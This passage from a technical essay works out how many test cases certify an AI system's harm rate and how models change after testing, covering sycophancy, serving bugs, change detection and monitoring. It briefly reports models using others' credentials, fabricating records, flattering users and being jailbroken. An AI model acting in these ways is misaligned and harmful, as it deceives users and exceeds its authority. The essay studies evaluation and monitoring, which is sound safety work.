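Testers can include a search in the definition of a case. Suppose a case consists of a request and 20 fixed rewordings, and its harm is the highest score among the 20. Testing a single rule still takes 738 such cases. For refusal filters of dimension 11, the number is about 561,000, the same as for templates with 20 variants each, because taking the maximum instead of the average does not increase the number of patterns the filters can produce. Testers could also treat one complete run of an automated attack as a case. Then 738 runs from independently drawn starting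 points would estimate that attack's success rate to within 0.05.

The certificate then covers this attack but not better ones. OpenAI gives auditor agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour, and these agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but it does not estimate how often the failure happens in ordinary use, because the agents change tasks and environments to provoke it.

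A single successful attack can also change the distribution of requests, because attackers share what they find. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to make Claude Fable 5 unavailable three days after its release because of a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards), according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A request that was one in 10 million before release may become common within days, and a certificate based on earlier traffic does not cover that change.

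### Rules that change the cases they meet

Users adapt even without hostile intent. If a filter refuses requests with certain words, people learn to avoid those words, and the filter then receives different requests from those in the test. Haussler's framework assumes that actions do not affect outcomes, but the filter's decisions also affect which requests come next.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They let the distribution of cases depend on the deployed rule, so each rule h has its own distribution D(h). The expected harm of h on D(h) is what matters, but a test on cases from before deployment measures the expected harm of h on some other distribution.

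Developers often retrain on new data whenever the cases change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the rule's settings and the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in those settings. The resulting rule is stable, meaning that it is the best rule for the distribution it brings about. Another rule might still do less harm on the distribution that it brings about, although the two rules cannot be far apart when the distribution responds weakly. If the distribution responds too strongly, retraining may never converge. A refusal filter with a sharp cut-off does not meet the smoothness condition, so its developer could keep lowering the cut-off indefinitely as users adapt.

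A rule can converge and still cause a lot of harm, so even a stable rule needs a certificate. Testers can get one by drawing 738 cases from real use after users have adapted to the rule, but it covers only that rule. To certify a list of 1,000 versions, testers need 2,120 cases per version instead of 2,120 in total, because each version has its own distribution of cases. Testing each version on a small group of users may also understate the harm, because people have less reason to learn how to get round a filter that few of them encounter.

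If testers can bound how far users adapt, the original test may still be enough. Suppose a filter refuses requests with risk scores above 0.7, and users can reword a request to lower its score by at most 0.1 without changing how harmful the answer is. Any request that now gets through had an original score of at most 0.8. If refusals are harmless and the mix of underlying requests stays the same, the expected harm after users adapt is at most what a filter with a cut-off of 0.8 would have allowed before they adapted. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality covers all cut-offs at once, so testers can compute an upper bound on this harm from the original 738 cases.

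## Models that change after the test

A certificate covers the decision rules that testers specified before the test. A product name such as GPT-4o does not identify a single rule, because a company can change almost any part of the system and keep the name. If a change, however small, produces a rule outside the certified class, the certificate no longer applies.

### What can change under the same name

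An earlier example used about 2,020 cases to certify 600 combinations of system prompt, temperature and tools, each with any refusal cut-off. The table shows which later changes that certificate would cover.

| What changes | Is the new rule in the certified class? |
|---|---|
| Weights | No, unless the new version existed before the test and was on the list |
| System prompt | Yes, if it is one of the 50 approved prompts |
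| Tools | Yes, if it is one of the three approved sets and the tools themselves still work as they did in the test |
| Memory | Yes, but the cases may no longer resemble those in the test |
| Sampling settings | Yes, if the temperature is one of the four on the list and no other setting changes |
| Serving software | Usually not, because testers rarely list it |
| Fine-tuning by users | No, because users create these versions after the test |

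An assistant's memory is part of its input, so new memories change the cases but not the decision rule. If testers ran every case with an empty memory, they sampled from the wrong distribution for users who have talked to the assistant for months.

Serving software includes the code that picks each token, the numerical precision of the calculations and the system that sends requests to servers. Each of these can change a model's answers even when the weights stay the same.

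Fine-tuning by users is a particular concern because it can affect behaviour beyond the task being trained. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on a narrow task weakened a model's safety training or caused misbehaviour on unrelated subjects.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

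Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy, and a trial that measures whether users like the answers is poorly suited to detecting flattery.

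OpenAI suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own caused the problem when combined. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had evaluated the combined model before release, but the tests did not measure the relevant harm, and a larger sample scored the same way would have missed it too.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. The name GPT-4o therefore referred to at least three different decision rules in less than a week.

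### Claude in August 2025

In the second case, the weights stayed the same and the faults were in the serving software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's answers worse between August and early September.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8 per cent of requests from 5 August. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third came from a compiler and sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

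Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers spot-check it, and tries it on a small group of users. These evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic's report concerns the quality of answers and gives no harm scores, but its figures can be used to work out what a harm test could have detected. A fault affecting 0.8 per cent of requests can raise expected harm by at most 0.008, far less than a margin of 0.05. At 16 per cent, the increase could reach 0.16, but only a test on the live servers at the right time would find it. The average also doesn't reflect how unevenly the fault was spread. A user whose request went to the wrong server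 was likely to be sent there again, and about 30 per cent of active Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. In April 2026, it published another report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about three changes to its coding product. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and one added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter answers. Weeks of internal tests had shown no problem with the new line, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

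### Detecting silent changes from outside

Customers and auditors usually cannot see such changes, but they can test for them by sending the same request repeatedly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed. They therefore compare average log probabilities over two periods and use a permutation test, which shuffles the results between the periods to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

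The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes confirmed a specific one, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

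In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in models without using token probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, report. They search for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A provider's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model started going to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

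A provider might also replace the model on only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider cannot recognise the audit prompts and send them to the right model.

These methods show that something has changed but not whether harm has increased. Some react to harmless changes in hardware or software. *KBF* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by comparing the model's most likely answers, which such changes alter less often. An alarm is a reason to run a new harm test, but the absence of an alarm doesn't extend the old certificate, because a change to a tool, for instance, may not affect the reply to "x".

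### Releasing the best of several outputs

Many systems write several answers, score them with a second model and release the highest-scoring one. This is a different rule from releasing the first answer, even though the tested model writes every answer.

Suppose each answer has a 3 per cent chance of being harmful, independently of the others, and the system releases whichever of 16 answers a scoring model ranks highest. If the scoring model always ranks harmful answers above harmless ones, perhaps because they are more detailed, the system releases a harmful answer whenever at least one of the 16 is harmful, which happens 39 per cent of the time. If it always ranks them last, the system almost never releases one. A test of single answers can't distinguish these cases. In general, choosing among N answers can multiply expected harm by up to N.

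In *The geometry of AI validation*, Fitas (2026) calculates exactly how much uncertainty remains when testers know only the average results of smaller searches. If single answers are correct half the time, the best of N can be correct with any probability from 2⁻ᴺ to 1 − 2⁻ᴺ. Even if testers know the exact average for every search size from 1 to 10, by his formula the success rate for the best of 100 can still be anywhere between 0.13 and 0.87 in the least favourable case.

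The range can also be wide for real data. Fitas found that the measured averages for searches of one to eight programs by a model with 8 billion parameters were compatible with success rates from 0.186 to 0.992 for the best of 100 programs. The actual rate was 0.715. He cautions that the extremes are possible but not typical.

A larger search can also improve the average while making some cases much worse. When a model of the same size attempted 127 school mathematics problems, increasing the search from one answer to 4,096 raised average accuracy from 76.8 to 88.2 per cent. But accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on 14 problems, and by 48 points on one of them.

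The solution is to record how the scoring model ranked each answer and check selected answers for correctness. Fitas proves that, for a given accuracy across all search sizes up to N, the number of answers to check needs to grow only with the logarithm of N, whereas the number to generate grows in proportion to N. In a test with 500 checks, concentrating them on highly ranked answers cut the error for the 8-billion-parameter model from 0.143 to 0.060, compared with choosing answers uniformly. (The error here is the largest over search sizes from 1 to 100, at the 95th percentile of repeated trials.)

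The same idea works for a harm certificate. To certify every search size from 1 to 100 in the running example, the union bound requires 1,659 requests. Testers generate 100 answers to each request, in order, and score an answer for harm only if the scoring model ranks it above all the earlier ones, since no search would release any of the others. With independent answers, this happens about 5.2 times per request on average. The test therefore needs 165,900 answers but only about 8,600 harm scores. The certificate doesn't cover a new scoring model, because that would change which answers the system releases.

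### Retesting every version

For most other changes, the simplest remedy is to test the new version. If a developer expects 50 versions and wants a total failure probability of 0.05, each test can have a failure probability of at most 0.001. That takes about 1,520 fresh cases per version, or 76,000 in all.

She doesn't need to know the number of versions in advance. If she allows version k a failure probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), the total never exceeds 0.05, however many versions she tests. The first version then needs 877 cases, the 50th needs 2,307 and the 1,000th needs about 3,500.

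Reusing test cases can reduce the total number needed, as long as the results reveal little to the developer. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that tests each new version automatically and tells its users when they need new test data. Its three arrangements would require the following numbers of cases for 50 versions in the running example.

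| What the developer learns | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until all 50 tests are over | about 1,520 |
| Pass or fail after each test, with new cases after the first pass | about 1,520 per set of cases |
| Pass or fail after each test, with the same cases throughout | about 7,670 |

The second arrangement needs no more cases than the first because, until a version passes, the developer learns only that the previous versions failed. However, each new set of cases has its own failure probability of 0.05, so a developer who wants a single guarantee over many sets has to divide that 0.05 among them.

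The first arrangement could also suit a provider whose customers fine-tune its model. One secret set of 2,580 cases is enough to certify 10,000 customers' versions, as long as no customer uses the results to train another version. Each certificate would cover the provider's distribution of requests, which may differ from the customer's.

A new version can reduce average harm while increasing it for one group of users. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) therefore compares the old and new versions on the same fresh cases within each predefined group, and keeps the old version if the new one fails. If a release must pass in every group, testers don't need to divide the failure probability among the groups, for the same reason as with a filter that must meet two limits at once. With 2,397 pairs of answers per group, the one-sided margin for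 the increase in harm is 0.05.

### Testing only the differences

An update that affects few cases can't add much expected harm. If the old and new versions behave differently on at most a share τ of cases, and the harm in any case is at most M, then expected harm rises by at most τM, because the two versions do the same harm in all other cases.

Suppose the old version's certified upper limit is 0.08 and the auditor's limit is 0.10. The new version passes if τ, the share of cases on which the two versions behave differently, is at most 0.02. If the versions behave identically on 149 random cases, testers can be 95 per cent confident that τ is below 0.02. They don't have to score these cases for harm. The failure probabilities of the two tests add up to 0.10, so testers who want 0.05 overall have to make both tests stricter.

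Testers should compare each version with the one they certified, rather than with the version just before it. Ten updates that each change 2 per cent of cases could change 20 per cent in total.

If the versions differ more often, testers need to score only the cases on which the versions differ. Suppose τ is at most 0.10. The difference in harm is then 0 on at least 90 per cent of cases, so its variance is small. By Bennett's inequality, 7,620 cases are enough to estimate the change in expected harm to within 0.01. The versions would differ on at most about 762 of these, and only those need scores. Renggli and colleagues calculate that, with the same limit on τ, 2,188 labels per version are enough to measure a change in accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99 per cent reliability. Measuring a single version's accuracy that precisely with Hoeffding's inequality takes more than 46,000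 labels.

This approach suits refusal filters, whose decisions are easy to compare. It is less useful for models that write text, because two versions rarely use exactly the same words, even when their answers are equally harmless. Testers could count only differences in harm scores, but then they would have to score every answer.

*Where Did the Update Go?* points out that a useful update is supposed to change some decisions, so the overall rate of disagreement between the old and new versions can't be small. The paper proposes that the developer declare, before training, which cases the update should affect. Testers then certify that decisions on other cases rarely change. For example, suppose an update should affect only questions about medicines, which make up 5 per cent of requests, and the two versions agree on 738 random requests about other subjects. Expected harm can then rise by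 at most about 0.054, and testers can lower this limit by testing answers about medicines separately.

The same inequality shows why an overall score can hide a serious fault. If a fault affects 4 per cent of the tasks in a test, it can't lower the overall score by more than 4 percentage points, so it can't be detected by checking for a drop of 5 points. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) found in a small pilot that a limit of this kind ruled out detecting most of the faults whose affected tasks it could identify. Scoring the affected tasks separately helps detect such faults, unlike adding more tasks of the same kind.

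### Monitoring in use

Developers can also score a random sample of real cases after release. If they check the results every day with an ordinary confidence bound, they will eventually get a false alarm, because each check has its own chance of error, so they need a bound that holds at all times simultaneously.

One simple way to get such a bound is to divide the failure probability among all possible sample sizes. If the bound after t cases has failure probability δ/(t(t + 1)), the total is at most δ, and Hoeffding's one-sided margin becomes

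√[ln(t(t + 1)/δ) / (2t)].

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses sharper bounds of this kind. Its procedure uses the original test to calculate an upper limit on harm, then calculates a lower limit on average harm in use after each new case. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, even if the distribution of cases keeps drifting. Developers can replace the upper limit from the test with a fixed limit such as 0.10.

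Suppose expected harm is 0.20 from the first day and the auditor's limit is 0.10. With the simple margin above and δ = 0.05, the alarm will typically sound after about 820 scored cases. A single check at a time fixed in advance would need about 150.

Detection takes much longer if the system starts out safe. If expected harm is 0.03 for the first 10,000 scored cases and then jumps to 0.20, the early results keep the average low, and the alarm needs about 12,000 more cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every case and raise the alarm as soon as any test does. This makes false alarms certain eventually, but testers can control how often they happen. If each test has a failure probability of one in a million, false alarms are on average at least a million cases apart, and the tests typically detect the jump to 0.20 within about 1,420 cases.

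The alarm comes only after harm has happened. If the developer scores one request in 100, users will have sent about 142,000 requests before the alarm, and the answers will have done as much total harm as 28,400 fully harmful ones. Monitoring is therefore better suited to harms that are individually small or reversible. The absence of an alarm also doesn't certify the model, because harm may have risen too recently or by too little for the monitor to detect.

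Monitoring a model's errors can produce far fewer false alarms than monitoring for any change. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) studied language models that return a set of possible answers to multiple-choice questions, where the set should miss the right answer at most 10 per cent of the time. When the model's scores shifted in a way that caused no additional misses, a general test for changes raised an alarm in 96.9 per cent of trials, compared with 0.3 per cent for a monitor that tracked misses. When a smaller model replaced the original, the miss rate rose to 15.4 per cent with settings calibrated on the old model's scores, but was 8.9 per cent with fresh calibration data.

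Tracking harm requires knowing what harm occurred, and for decisions such as loans this may take weeks or months to find out. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) studies this delay and notes that no one had yet applied bounds valid at every moment to evidence for governance.

### Systems that keep learning

If a system updates its weights after each conversation, testers can't list in advance the rules it will use. Next month's rule depends on future conversations, which depend partly on how the system behaves until then. The class must therefore include every setting of the weights that the updates could reach. If that means all settings of an 8-billion-weight model, a uniform guarantee requires about 18 trillion cases, as calculated earlier.

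Developers can make the class manageable again by limiting what the system may learn. They could freeze the weights and let the system adjust only controls that the certificate already covers, such as the choice among 50 prompts. They could also prepare 1,024 small add-ons to the network before the test and let the system switch between them. Certifying all of these takes about 2,125 cases. If the system could instead write its own add-on with a million 16-bit numbers, the union bound would require about 2.2 billion cases because the add-on has so many possible settings.

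Another option is to certify the learning procedure itself as a single policy. This works if the system learns separately from each user and never shares what it has learned between users. A case is then one user's whole history, including every update, and 738 independently sampled users are enough. The certificate covers only histories as long as those in the test. If the system learns from all its users together, there is only one history, so the sample size is 1.

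Developers could also allow any update but limit its effects. For example, they could keep the certified version running alongside the learning one, compare their decisions on a random sample of cases, and switch back when the rate of disagreement may have exceeded τ. As long as the rate stays below τ, expected harm is at most τM above that of the certified version. Checking the rate continuously requires bounds valid at every moment, and the method is again practical mainly for systems whose decisions are easy to compare.

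Medical regulators already have a procedure for agreeing on limits before a product changes. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites principles for "predetermined change control plans" that the American, Canadian and British regulators published in 2023. In such a plan, the manufacturer of a machine-learning device specifies the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. To support a harm certificate, the plan would also have to define the permitted changes precisely enough for testers to count the resulting rules or bound their complexity.
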